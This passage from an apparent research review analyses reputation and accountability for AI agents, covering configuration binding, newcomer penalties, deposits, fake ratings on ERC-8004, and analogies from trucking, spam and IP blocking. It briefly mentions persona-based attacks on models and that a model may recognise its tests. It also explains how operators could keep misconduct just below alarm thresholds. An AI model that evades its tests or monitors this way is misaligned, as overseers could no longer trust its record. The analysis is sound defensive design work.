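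They go too far when they add that a character engineers have to maintain is not the kind of self reputation requires. A restaurant's hygiene grade is informative even though the kitchen stays clean only because somebody keeps cleaning it. Engineers can maintain a persona in a similar way. Lu and colleagues kept part of two models' internal activity within its usual range, which cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without making the models less capable.

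The paper has drawn little direct response since May 2026. *Identity Is More Than Recall* cites it for questioning whether changeable modules can ground a lasting reputation, without arguing for or against it. Other recent work also raises the risk of silent swaps and tries to prevent them. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could build a good reputation and then secretly substitute a malicious model. Their design ties an agent's identity to its model, its measured behaviour, a cryptographic key and a human who is liable for it. The design adopts much of what Hu and colleagues recommend without giving up on accountability.

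### Binding the record to the configuration

Hu and colleagues want to replace reputation with controls that act before or during a job. One is *configuration binding*, which uses cryptography to tie an agent's identifier to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. The operator could prove that the agent was running the declared version without revealing a secret prompt. Software would also monitor the agent as it worked and step in automatically if something went wrong. If a booking agent tried to charge a card twice, for instance, the software could block the payment and suspend the agent.

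Blocking a second charge is better than reading about it in a review. But monitors can enforce only written rules, and many things customers care about are hard to specify, such as whether an agent chose a sensible connection in Frankfurt. Customers also have to choose among agents that all obey the rules. Hu and colleagues mention insurance as another possible safeguard and note that insurers do not yet have methods to price it. To develop those methods, insurers would probably want records of agents' past behavior.

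Hu and colleagues acknowledge a *granularity problem* with configuration binding but leave open how large a change must be to count as a new configuration. Suppose an instance does 100 jobs a month and its operator edits the prompt twice a week. If every edit resets the record, the record will never cover more than about 12 jobs. An agent with a 1% complaint rate has an 89% chance of completing 12 jobs without a complaint, and an agent with a 5% rate still has a 54% chance, so customers could hardly tell them apart. If changes to memory also reset the record, an agent that saves a note after each job would never have a record longer than one job.

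Ignoring small changes is also risky, because one new line in a prompt can instruct an agent to stall every refund. Some proposals list the changes that matter. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes discarding old evidence when a provider changes the system behind a stable name, and letting evidence expire over time. *The Moving Target* (2026), which audited trust scores across successive releases of open-source models, recommends retesting after any change to the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the chat template, the model's size or the training recipe. It does not set a threshold for acceptable drift.

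The experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests a more flexible rule, under which an agent is tested before and after a change and keeps its record unless the change alters its behaviour more than a simple restart does. They measured each version of an agent over 480 runs, which an instance doing 100 jobs a month would take nearly five months to match. But tests cover only some kinds of conduct, and a model may recognise them.

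A market could carry over part of a model's record to each new version. This would avoid a complete reset, but an operator could still earn good ratings with one version and then replace it with a bad one that inherits some of them. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) found a similar problem in systems that use an agent's record at one skill to estimate its ability at another. These systems need less data, but they let agents use a good record at one skill to gain unearned trust at another.

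Resets also create bad incentives. An operator whose agent has a good record would have a reason not to fix a known fault, because the fix would erase the record. An operator whose agent has a bad record could erase the complaints by changing one word of the prompt, without taking a new name. The new evaluation might catch the worst agents, but one that passed would look like any other newcomer, so the operator's gain would depend on how customers treat newcomers.

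## Whether a fresh instance escapes a bad record

An operator that replaces an instance that has a bad record gains only if customers treat the new instance better than the old one. They have no reason to do that if the record belongs to the operator. If each instance has its own record, customers can protect themselves only by distrusting every instance they don't know. This newcomer penalty also affects honest newcomers.

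In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how large the penalty on newcomers has to be and how much everyone loses because of it. They had eBay and online forums in mind, but their model applies wherever people can get a new name for free.

### Permanent names and free ones

The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, players pair up at random and each chooses to cooperate or defect. The table gives a player's payoff.

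| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

A player scores 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. After each period, new players replace a share α of the players, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can look up the history of a name but cannot see who is using it. Players sometimes defect by mistake.

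With permanent names, a mild rule keeps nearly everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 in that period. To return to good standing, it must cooperate in the next period with a partner who defects, for a payoff of −1 instead of 1. This loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1 unless the player is likely to have left by then. The average payoff stays close to the maximum of 1.

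This rule fails when anyone can change names freely, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it. In theory, a much harsher rule would still work, in which everyone defects forever once anyone defects. But then one accidental defection or one vandal would end all cooperation.

### Paying dues

The best arrangement that still works when participants make mistakes requires newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer always cooperates, but a veteran, whose name has a clean history, sometimes defects against the newcomer. In all other cases, everyone cooperates. A cheat who changes names has to start again as a newcomer.

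Let *q* be the chance that a veteran defects when it meets a newcomer. The newcomer loses 2 each time and the veteran gains 1. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and a veteran meets a newcomer with probability α. Over one period, a veteran therefore expects to earn more than a newcomer by

$$2q(1-\alpha) + q\alpha = q(2-\alpha)$$

A cheat gains 1 and has a 1 − α chance of still being around to pay the dues. In a large market with few mistakes, cheating stops being profitable when

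$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q \geq 1$$

If veterans charge no more than this requires, the average payoff per period is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 10 periods | 5 periods |
| Chance that a veteran exploits a newcomer | 58% | 69% |
| Newcomer's expected payoff in its first period | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Average payoff for all players | 0.947 | 0.889 |

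With free names, this market therefore loses about 5% of its potential earnings when a tenth of the players change each period, and about 11% when a fifth do. The loss per player over a whole stay is about the same in both cases, a little over half a unit. The market loses more with faster turnover because more of its players are new.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. Veterans have to earn enough more than newcomers to make it unprofitable to cheat and return as a newcomer. Veterans exploiting newcomers creates that gap with the smallest loss in total payoff. When a veteran exploits a newcomer, the pair's total payoff falls by only 1, from 2 to 1, and the newcomer ends up 3 behind. If two newcomers defected against each other instead, their total payoff would fall by 2, and each would fall only 1 further behind the veterans.

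A more lenient scheme would charge newcomers dues only after a period in which someone had defected. This might work in a small group, but if each of 1,000 players has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in any period, only about one period in 23,000 would pass without a defection, and newcomers would nearly always have to pay.

The proof also implies that newcomers should earn trust by offering a discount instead of starting with only small jobs. Whatever they give up in a discount goes to someone else, while limiting them to small jobs wastes business that they could have done well. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and collectors of the card game *Magic* expect a trader without a reputation to mail their card first.

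### Instances that do not last

These results assume that α is below 0.3, or an average stay of more than about three periods. Many agent instances won't last that long, and one that closes after a single job has no second period in which to pay dues. The condition for *q* implies that once α passes about 0.38, players gain by cheating even if veterans exploit every newcomer they meet.

It makes little difference whether the instance or its operator decides to cheat. An operator that already plans to close an instance after its current job loses nothing if that job ruins the instance's reputation, since the replacement would have to earn trust as a newcomer anyway.

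In the example of the ten copies, a new instance charges 40 cents less per job for its first 500 jobs. With that discount, replacing an established instance costs $205 rather than $5. If each cheat has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the record, the smallest cheat worth attempting rises from just over 50 cents to just over $20. This is a big improvement, but only for an instance the operator means to keep.

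Honest operators pay for that improvement whenever they replace an instance for innocent reasons, such as moving to a new server. An operator that replaces each instance after 1,000 jobs gives up an average of 20 cents a job. One that replaces each instance after 500 or fewer gives up the full 40 cents on every job and never has an agent that customers trust.

### Entry fees and names for life

Charging an entry fee for each new name can replace making newcomers earn trust over time. A cheat has to pay again to start over, so customers can trust newcomers from the first day. If the market shares the fees among its members, the money stays in the market. But members then have a reason to stay just to collect their share, and those who expect to leave soon may never get their money back.

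The market could keep the fees or give them to charity, but no single fee suits both rich and poor. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market with 10% turnover in which rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. By the payoffs above, a fee would have to be at least 111 to deter the rich players. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 during its stay, so it would never join. In an agent market, a fee that deterred a company with a thousand instances could keep out a hobbyist with one.

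Another option is for a trusted intermediary to give each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each market, which nobody can replace. People may still trade under ordinary names, but others distrust those names, so in equilibrium nobody uses them. This restores nearly full cooperation without dues or fees.

The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Using a technique called a blind signature, it checks the applicant's true identity and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary could still guess that the newest name in the market belongs to the latest applicant, so anyone worried about privacy has to wait a while before using the name.

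The scheme also requires the intermediary to tell whether an applicant has applied before. It can do this for a person, and to some extent for a company, but not for an instance that its operator can copy at will. Names for life therefore suit operators much better than instances.

### Cashing in a good name

The stakes in the prisoner's dilemma are the same for everyone, but in a real market an agent with a good reputation gets more business and so can steal more. Gatta and colleagues model this by treating reputation as capital that an agent can either keep earning from or cash in by cheating.

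The model scores an agent's record from 0 to 1 for its level (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much recent history supports them). In the numerical examples, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent is

$$w = \sqrt{\text{level} \times \text{maturity}}$$

An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.04 would get only a fifth of the maximum volume.

In each period that an agent works honestly, it earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business, less the cost of the effort. If it cashes in, it takes a share θ of the money customers have entrusted to it, then pays a reset cost *r*. In the baseline example, *f* is 6 cents on the dollar, θ is 70 cents on the dollar and *r* is 0.05, or 5% of the largest possible volume. A new identity starts with a level and maturity of 0.01 each.

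A better reputation can make an agent either more honest or more dangerous. If β is the value today of a dollar in the next period, and records change very slowly, reputation makes cheating more tempting when

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. With β at 0.9, it comes to 60 cents for each dollar of business, less than the 70 cents the agent could steal. With β at 0.95, it is $1.20, and agents with better records have more reason to stay honest. β is higher when customers arrive more often, so reputation should deter a busy agent from stealing more effectively than it deters one with a few large jobs.

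When β is 0.9, the model's formula implies that an agent will stay honest until its volume reaches about 45% of the maximum, then take the money and disappear. Customers who looked for the best-established agent would pick one that was about to cheat them.

Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that must take a new identity after cheating with one that keeps its old name. If the agent had a good record, cheating is usually more tempting when it can keep the name, because much of the record survives. An agent with 500 good jobs and one recorded cheat still has a 99.8% success rate, so starting fresh would leave it worse off. Operators will want to reset an identity only when its record is worse than a blank one. They have little need to do so if the market averages one serious cheat into a long record.

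### When a deposit helps

Suppose the agent has to lock up a deposit equal to a share *k* of the business it handles. A cheat forfeits the deposit, so cheating yields only θ − *k* per dollar of business. Let *a* be what an honest agent loses per period, for each dollar locked up, by not using the money elsewhere.

If the agent thought only about the current period and honest work took no effort, the deposit would have to be at least

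$$k = \frac{\theta - f - r/w_{\max}}{1-a}$$

With the baseline numbers and *a* at 3%, the deposit is about 61% of the business the agent handles. It falls to about 8% for an agent that takes its future into account, using the formula for the agent's long-run choice with β at 0.9 and records that change very slowly. Such an agent, entrusted with $1,000, would lock up $80 instead of $610, because the risk of losing its reputation would provide the rest of the deterrence.

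A cheat forfeits the deposit once, while an honest agent pays to keep it locked up, at a rate of *a* per period. If *a* is less than 1 − β, a larger deposit makes cheating less tempting for every agent. If *a* is greater, keeping the deposit for ever costs more than losing it, and a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business. When β is 0.95, the threshold is 5% per period. Even above that threshold, a larger deposit did not lead honest agents to cheat, provided that *a* stayed below the fee and records changed very slowly.

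Larger deposits can also hurt customers, because the model predicts that they make agents that never cheat work less carefully. The deposit makes future business less profitable, so good ratings are worth less effort. Agents with high ratings also try less hard, since another good review adds little, while agents with mature records try harder. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it.

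For short-lived instances, a deposit has an advantage over any record because the market can hold the money until customers have had time to complain, even if the instance has already closed. But somebody has to decide whether the agent cheated. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to deposits because many internet users distrusted any central authority that might make that decision.

### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

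ERC-8004, the blockchain standard that keeps a separate record for each registered agent, requires no deposit and has no official penalty for newcomers. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. They also collected the files that agents linked to, the transaction fees, and payments in the form used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web.

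One count put the number of registered agents at 173,473. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
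| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Part of the concentration in ownership comes from platforms that register agents for other people. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

Faking a reputation is cheap because the standard's own summary is a plain average and the ratings in it can be almost any size. To move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

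$$(n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would prevent this, but scores would still be easy to manipulate, because the median agent on each blockchain would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in traceable payments, 259 times the cost of changing its score.

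Sybils are accounts that one party controls while posing as many. Xiong and colleagues looked for them by tracing which wallet first funded each reviewer's wallet, then grouping reviewers with a common source. Reviewers who share a source don't necessarily share an owner, so some of those flagged may be innocent. But the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, which looks automated. On BNB Smart Chain, the roughly 45 flagged wallets supplied 96% of the ratings.

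Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged ratings weren't all favorable. On every blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task as evidence of a real job.

The Sybil figures measure the cost of fake reviewers, not how often operators abandon an agent with a bad record and register another. They do show that a newcomer penalty would be easy to avoid with fake ratings, and a penalty avoided this way would not deter resets. At the median prices, faking the 500 ratings that a new booking agent needs would cost $1.35 on Base and $27.50 on Ethereum, far less than the $200 it would give up by earning them.

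Cheap ratings also make many resets unnecessary. An operator whose agent has a bad score can raise the score for less than a cent on Base and keep the same name. If future versions of ERC-8004 accept only ratings backed by payments, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, raising a score will become harder and resets will become more attractive. Owners may already have spare identities. More than half of the agents registered on Ethereum had never been activated, and one transaction there registered 182 agents at once.

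### Trucking companies that change their names

American trucking has had this problem for decades. Every company that carries freight or passengers between states needs a number from the US Department of Transportation, which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) uses to track the company's inspections and crashes. Companies with bad records sometimes close and reopen under a new number. Regulators call them chameleon carriers, and the government has tried to count them.

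A bus or trucking company could once escape a bad safety record with almost no effort. According to *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, it could apply online for a new registration using the same name, address, phone number and officers as before, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had no process for detecting this. In August 2008, a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. Investigators found that FMCSA had ordered the company running it off the road two months earlier, and that the company had re-registered as a new one.

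The following year, GAO identified 20 bus companies that had probably done the same. FMCSA had shut down one of them, in California, for not paying a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. Its successor operated from a shop where the old company's brochures and business cards were still on the counter.

For the 2012 report, GAO compared new applicants from 2005 to 2010 with every carrier registered since 1974. It flagged an applicant if its details matched those of an older company and that company had a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. The number flagged rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Of the flagged applicants, 18% were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. A match does not prove that a company was hiding its record, because owners can have good reasons to re-register, such as a death or a divorce. Even so, the old records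 were informative about the companies' conduct under their new names, so customers and regulators lost useful information whenever a reset succeeded.

About 66,000 carriers applied in 2010, so fewer than 2% of them were suspects. A newcomer penalty on every applicant would have fallen almost entirely on innocent companies. With matching, suspicion falls on the likely cheats instead. In Friedman and Resnick's model, free names reduce cooperation because nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer. If a market could usually tell them apart, cooperation would be nearly as high as with permanent names.

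FMCSA began checking applications from bus companies after the Sherman crash and later added household movers, but the two groups made up only 2% of new applicants. FMCSA's *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) describes a prototype that screened applications automatically, following the auditors' recommendations. GAO later recorded that the agency extended its checks to all new applicants in February 2016.

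Ten years later the problem remains. FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) describes a bill that would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, late October 2026) compares it with a rival bill, the SAFE Act, which would detect repeat offenders differently. FMCSA also has a new registration system, Motus, but was still stabilising it in September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). In the meantime, the agency had stopped penalising some carriers for failing to update their details, which is unlikely to make matching easier.

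A trucking company that changes its name usually keeps the same trucks, drivers and yard. An AI agent that re-registers under a new identity leaves fewer traces. Investigators could compare payment accounts, web addresses, prompts and the wallets that funded each registration, but an operator can change most of these in an afternoon.

### Who can reset, and at what price

The table uses the prices from the earlier examples.

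| Record attaches to | Who can escape it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The operator | $5 for a copy, plus a newcomer penalty of up to $200 |
| Model | The developer, by renaming the model | The good name of the old version, if it had one |
| Model | Any operator, by switching to another model | Adapting and retesting its prompts and tools |
| Operator | The owner, by forming a new company | $1,000, plus any newcomer penalty for the company |

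Per-instance records are the easiest to escape because the party that wants to escape them controls the identifiers. Penalizing newcomers helps, but only if ratings are hard to fake and instances last long enough to make up for the initial penalty.

With a record for the model, a careless operator can escape without even changing its own name.

The $1,000 cost of escaping an operator's record would rise sharply if customers also distrusted new companies. Suppose they paid each of a new company's instances $200 less in total until the company had proved itself. Moving a fleet of 1,000 instances to a new company would then cost $201,000, and the owner would have no reason to do it because escaping the old record was worth only $200,000.

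New companies, including honest ones, would face this penalty too, but there should be far fewer of them than new instances. Suppose that 1% of operators and 20% of instances are new in each period. By the formula for dues, distrusting new operators would cost the market about 0.5% of its potential earnings, compared with 11% for distrusting new instances. This saving depends on customers knowing which operator each instance belongs to and on companies being harder to replace than instances. The chameleon carriers show that determined owners can replace companies too.

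## Spreading blame thinly and sharing it too widely

If an operator spreads its misconduct across enough instances, no single instance's record looks bad, so the operator doesn't need to replace any of them. Pooling the records exposes the misconduct, but it can also hide one terrible instance in a large fleet.

### Two ways for a fleet to go wrong

The operator in the earlier example has 1,000 instances. Each does 100 jobs a month and normally draws complaints on 1% of them. If the market flags any instance with at least five complaints in a month, it will flag about three honest instances by chance in a normal month.

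Now suppose that every instance starts to draw complaints on 2% of its jobs, perhaps because the operator has cut back on checking their work. The chance that an instance reaches five complaints is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{100}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{100-k} \approx 0.051$$

The alarm therefore misses about 95% of the instances, although all of them have become twice as bad. The pooled record has 2,000 complaints where customers expected 1,000. The total in an honest month has a standard deviation of about 31, so the excess is over 30 standard deviations, too much to be luck.

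A more sensitive alarm doesn't help much. If it went off at three complaints, it would catch 32% of these instances, but in a month when every instance was honest, it would still flag 79 of them. Waiting for more evidence is slow. To catch nine in ten without a higher rate of false alarms than before, the market would have to judge each instance on about 2,400 jobs, which is two years of work.

Suppose instead that 999 instances are normal and one draws complaints on half its jobs. Its fifth complaint will arrive after about ten jobs, so its own record will reveal the problem within days. The operator's monthly total rises only to about 1,049 complaints, and an honest fleet receives at least that many about one month in 16. A customer who relied on the pooled record would expect a 1% risk of a bad job but face a 50% risk with that instance.

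| | Instances that set off the alarm | Complaints on the pooled record |
|---|---|---|
| Normal month | about 3 | 1,000 |
| Every instance at 2% | about 51 | 2,000 |
| One instance at 50% | about 4 | 1,049 |

Anyone who counted alarms across the fleet would notice the jump from 3 to 51. But they would need to know which instances belonged to the operator, and counting this way would in effect pool the instances' records.

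### How an operator would exploit each record

With a newcomer penalty, replacing an established instance costs $205 in the earlier example. Assume that every bad job draws a complaint. An instance that skimps on every job will do five bad jobs before the alarm goes off, so each one costs the operator $41. If the whole fleet skimps on an extra 1% of its jobs, it does 1,000 bad jobs a month and the operator must replace only about 47 more instances than usual, so each bad job costs a little under $10.

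An operator that knows the alarm threshold can avoid even that. It can have each instance work honestly for most of the month, then skimp just often enough to bring its total to four complaints. Honest work draws about one complaint per instance, which leaves room for three more. The fleet could then do about 3,000 bad jobs a month without setting off any extra alarms, while the pooled complaint total rose to about 4,000.

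If the record is pooled, the operator would concentrate its misconduct where it is most profitable. Suppose customers leave only when the month's total exceeds 1,100, the cut-off used earlier to allow for honest mistakes. One instance that cheats on half its jobs raises the chance that they leave that month to only about 5%. The operator can give that instance the most valuable jobs, or the customers who are least likely to complain. A plain count of complaints also gives a botched $5,000 charter flight the same weight as a botched $20 bus ticket.

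Larger fleets can hide more misconduct. The chance variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of jobs, so a fleet 100 times as large could hide about 1,000 bad jobs a month instead of 100. Those jobs would be a smaller share of the fleet's work, but the customers who got them would be no better off.

### Snowshoe spam

Blame spreading was a problem for email filters long before it was one for AI agents. Mail servers often filter messages by the record of the sending IP address, the number that identifies a machine or connection on the internet. Some spammers therefore send a modest amount from each of a great many addresses, so that none of them triggers a filter. This is called snowshoe spam, because a snowshoe spreads a load over a larger area.

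Snowshoe spam, which is spread across many addresses, made up 20–30% of all connections at typical mail servers by February 2009, according to *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009), a post by Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources for mail servers to block. The post quotes a seller who offered nine blocks of 256 addresses, spread across at least five internet providers, for $70,875 a month, or about $31 per address. Each block could send 8 million emails a day, or about 31,000 per address. The seller also promised to replace any block that Spamhaus had listed, though not within the first 60 days, so customers were paying for new identities as well as for spreading the blame.

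The sending addresses were as disposable as agent instances. The messages came from a server on another network and only passed through these addresses, so a spammer whose addresses got blocked could quickly switch the server to new ones. Spammers also kept renaming their companies, and some providers that had taken their money were reluctant to remove them.

In October 2009 Spamhaus (2009) announced an automatic list of single addresses that it had caught sending snowshoe spam. An address stayed on the list until a few days after the spam from it and its near neighbours had stopped, so even this list depended partly on what neighbouring addresses did. Spamhaus staff also went on listing whole ranges by hand and trying to identify the spammers behind them. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* still has a separate category for snowshoe ranges, particularly those with poor or frequently changing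 identification.

Spamhaus's current policy lets it extend a listing to more of a provider's addresses, to the provider's entire network or even to related networks. It may do so when a provider ignores its notices for a long time, or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back. This resembles the practice of medieval courts that seized the goods of a debtor's fellow townsmen only after the town had refused to pay. The provider can stop the spam, and the harm a wider listing does to its other customers gives it a reason to do so.

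Other lists, such as UCEPROTECT's Level 3, are quicker to include whole networks. According to *Non-Efficacious Use of UCEPROTECT RBL data in RIPEstat*, a 2023 complaint on a mailing list for network operators, Level 3 included a carrier with more than 350,000 customers because of one abusive address. The complaint suggests that the motive was a fee of 449 Swiss francs for quick removal. That is one side's account, but UCEPROTECT also warns that the list will probably harm innocent users. A message in another discussion, *Is anyone else out there aware that the UCEProtect Level 3 email blacklist blocks entire AS?*, quotes this warning and defends the list as one factor in a spam score. It attributes the harm to mail servers that reject messages solely because of the list. That distinction is sound, because abuse elsewhere on a network can justify checking a message more closely even when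 it doesn't justify blocking it.

### A taxi fleet in ten companies

Just as spammers divide their traffic to avoid notice, a business can divide its assets so that a victim who knows exactly what happened still finds little to claim. New York's highest court considered such a business in 1966, after a taxi ran down and severely injured John Walkovszky. The cab belonged to the Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two cabs, and Walkovszky alleged that William Carlton was a stockholder in ten such companies. Each cab apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. Walkovszky sued Carlton personally as well as the companies, alleging that the companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garage.

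The court decided five to two that the complaint gave no basis for making Carlton pay. Fuld (1966), in *Walkovszky v Carlton*, explained for the majority that if the companies were really fragments of one taxi business, the whole business would be responsible for the accident. Carlton himself would be responsible only if he was running the business as an individual, for instance by moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him, and the complaint had not alleged this in enough detail. Having little insurance was not enough to make him responsible, because the same rule would then apply to thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company. The majority said the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low.

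Judge Keating dissented. He argued that the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that a large fleet was bound to cause. He would have held liable any shareholder who helped run such a company.

The court let Walkovszky amend his complaint. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), four of five judges on the New York Appellate Division allowed the claim against Carlton to go ahead because it now alleged that he and the other owners were running the fleet as individuals.

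Dividing a fleet into small companies also leaves each one with too little of a safety record to judge. Suppose a cab in a careful fleet injures someone once in 20 years on average, and a cab in a careless fleet once in ten. A company with two of the careless cabs would injure someone about every five years, which would look like bad luck. Twenty careless cabs under one name would injure about two people a year, while 20 careful cabs would injure about one, and the difference would show within several years.

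Customers can add these records together without a court's permission, since doing so makes nobody pay for anyone else's accident, but they have to find out that the companies share a garage. Fuld's concern for owner-drivers also applies to agent markets, because a market that treated every small operator as probably part of a bigger one would penalise a hobbyist who runs only one agent.

### Innocent users behind shared addresses

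A combined record for Carlton's ten companies would cover cabs that the same people managed, but many shared records cover strangers, who are then blamed for conduct they cannot control.

Internet addresses offer a way to measure this. Many internet providers don't have enough addresses, so they put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Giotsas and Fayed studied the effects at Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for websites, in *One IP address, many users* (2025). They trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses, using more than 200,000 known examples, and compared the shared addresses with others.

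The traffic from shared addresses was no worse. The median share of requests that came from bots was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for other addresses, and the mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. But websites protected by Cloudflare restricted traffic from shared addresses three times as often. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because a shared address carries many people's requests, which makes legitimate traffic more likely to trigger a website's rules.

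An agent market could easily make the same mistake by counting total complaints instead of complaints per job. An alarm set at five complaints a month is reasonable for an instance that does 100 jobs a month, but an operator that does 100,000 would set it off every month even if its work was good.

Sharing also hides abusers. Some of the unshared addresses sent only bot traffic, while bots accounted for less than 15% of traffic from most shared ones, because ordinary users' traffic diluted theirs. A penalty on a shared address also tends to affect more people in Africa and much of Asia, where providers rely more on sharing because North American and European organisations received most of the early addresses.

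### How widely to block

A website that finds an abuser at one address has to decide how many of the surrounding addresses to block. Li and Freeman (2020), in *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, measured the trade-off with data from Facebook. They calculated the share of accounts at each address that were abusive on one day, then worked out what would have happened if Facebook had acted the next day against every address with a share above a threshold.

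They compared IPv4, the older addressing system, with IPv6, the newer one. People often share IPv4 addresses, and only a third of those addresses had a single user on a given day, compared with 95% of IPv6 addresses. IPv6 addresses are also grouped into blocks, and one common size, the /64, often covers a home or office network.

| What Facebook acts against | Threshold: any abusive account | Threshold: 10% abusive |
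|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address | Catches 65.8% of abusers, hits 27.1% of innocent users | Catches 9.7%, hits 0.16% |
| IPv6 /64 block | Catches 21.2%, hits 0.9% | Catches 19.8%, hits 0.2% |
| Single IPv6 address | Catches 14.3%, hits 0.9% | Catches 13.0%, hits 0.01% |

Acting against every IPv4 address with an abusive account would catch most abusers, but it would also affect more than a quarter of innocent users. Of the IPv4 addresses with an abusive account, 73% also had more than ten innocent users on the same day. Acting only when at least 10% of an address's accounts were abusive would spare almost all innocent users but let most abusers through.

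Acting on single IPv6 addresses catches few abusers at any threshold because abusers keep turning up at new ones, much as an operator can keep opening new instances. At the 10% threshold, acting on the whole /64 block catches about 50% more abusers but hits around 20 times as many innocent users. Acting on blocks can also catch fewer abusers. If Facebook had acted only where every account was abusive, it would have caught 7.6% of abusers using single addresses and only 4.2% using blocks. Blocks that contained only abusers one day often had innocent users the next, and this strict rule would also have ignored abusers in mixed blocks.

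Facebook was already catching most abusive accounts within a day, so these figures mainly describe short-lived ones. They also don't transfer directly to operators and instances, because an operator controls all its agents, while people who share an address cannot control each other. Blocking all of a cheating operator's agents doesn't punish other operators, though it may leave its customers with unfinished jobs. The comparison is much closer for an AI platform whose agents act for thousands of unrelated users.

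### AI platforms with one identity

When someone asks an AI service to order a pizza, the pizzeria's website may receive the request from an agent in the AI company's data centre instead of from that person's device. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that when Cloudflare detects an attack, the best response is often to block all further requests from the same source. If the source is an AI platform, this could cut off all of the platform's users, including legitimate ones. Websites usually tell visitors apart by their addresses, devices and software, but agents on one platform share a small range of addresses and run on the same hardware and software.

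Identifying the platform more reliably solves only part of the problem. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, notes that many agents already identify themselves so that websites can limit traffic by operator. But any program can copy another's name, and an IP address may belong to a cloud company that rents it out. A cryptographic signature would be harder to fake and would give a website a more reliable pooled record for the platform, but the website still couldn't separate the attacker from the people ordering pizza. Cloudflare opposes extending such signatures to individual users because that would threaten their privacy.

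Cloudflare suggests that platforms vouch for their users without naming them. A user would log in to the platform and receive a limited number of tokens, say 100 an hour, and each request to a website would use one up. The tokens rely on blind signatures, the technique that Friedman and Resnick wanted to use for once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A website can check that a token is genuine and unused, but not whose it is. A user who floods a website therefore runs out of tokens without affecting other users. The platform risks its own reputation, because the token issuer could stop trusting it if it let its users have too many tokens.

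A website cannot cancel simple tokens that an attacker has not yet used. Under a newer scheme, each user has a credential with a counter, and the website issues a fresh credential after every request. A website that detected abuse could presumably decline to issue the next one. That would shut out the abusive user without revealing who it was or affecting the platform's other users.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an early draft of a standard, proposes something similar for agents themselves. An agent would register with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the agent meets conditions such as belonging to a registered company. Websites would learn only which anchor had approved the agent. They could limit how many requests each agent made, but they could not block a particular agent, connect its visits or build a record of its conduct. The anchor would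 have to assess agents and pass the information on. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that an agent could collect several credentials if registration were cheap, and that patterns of misuse would become harder to detect.

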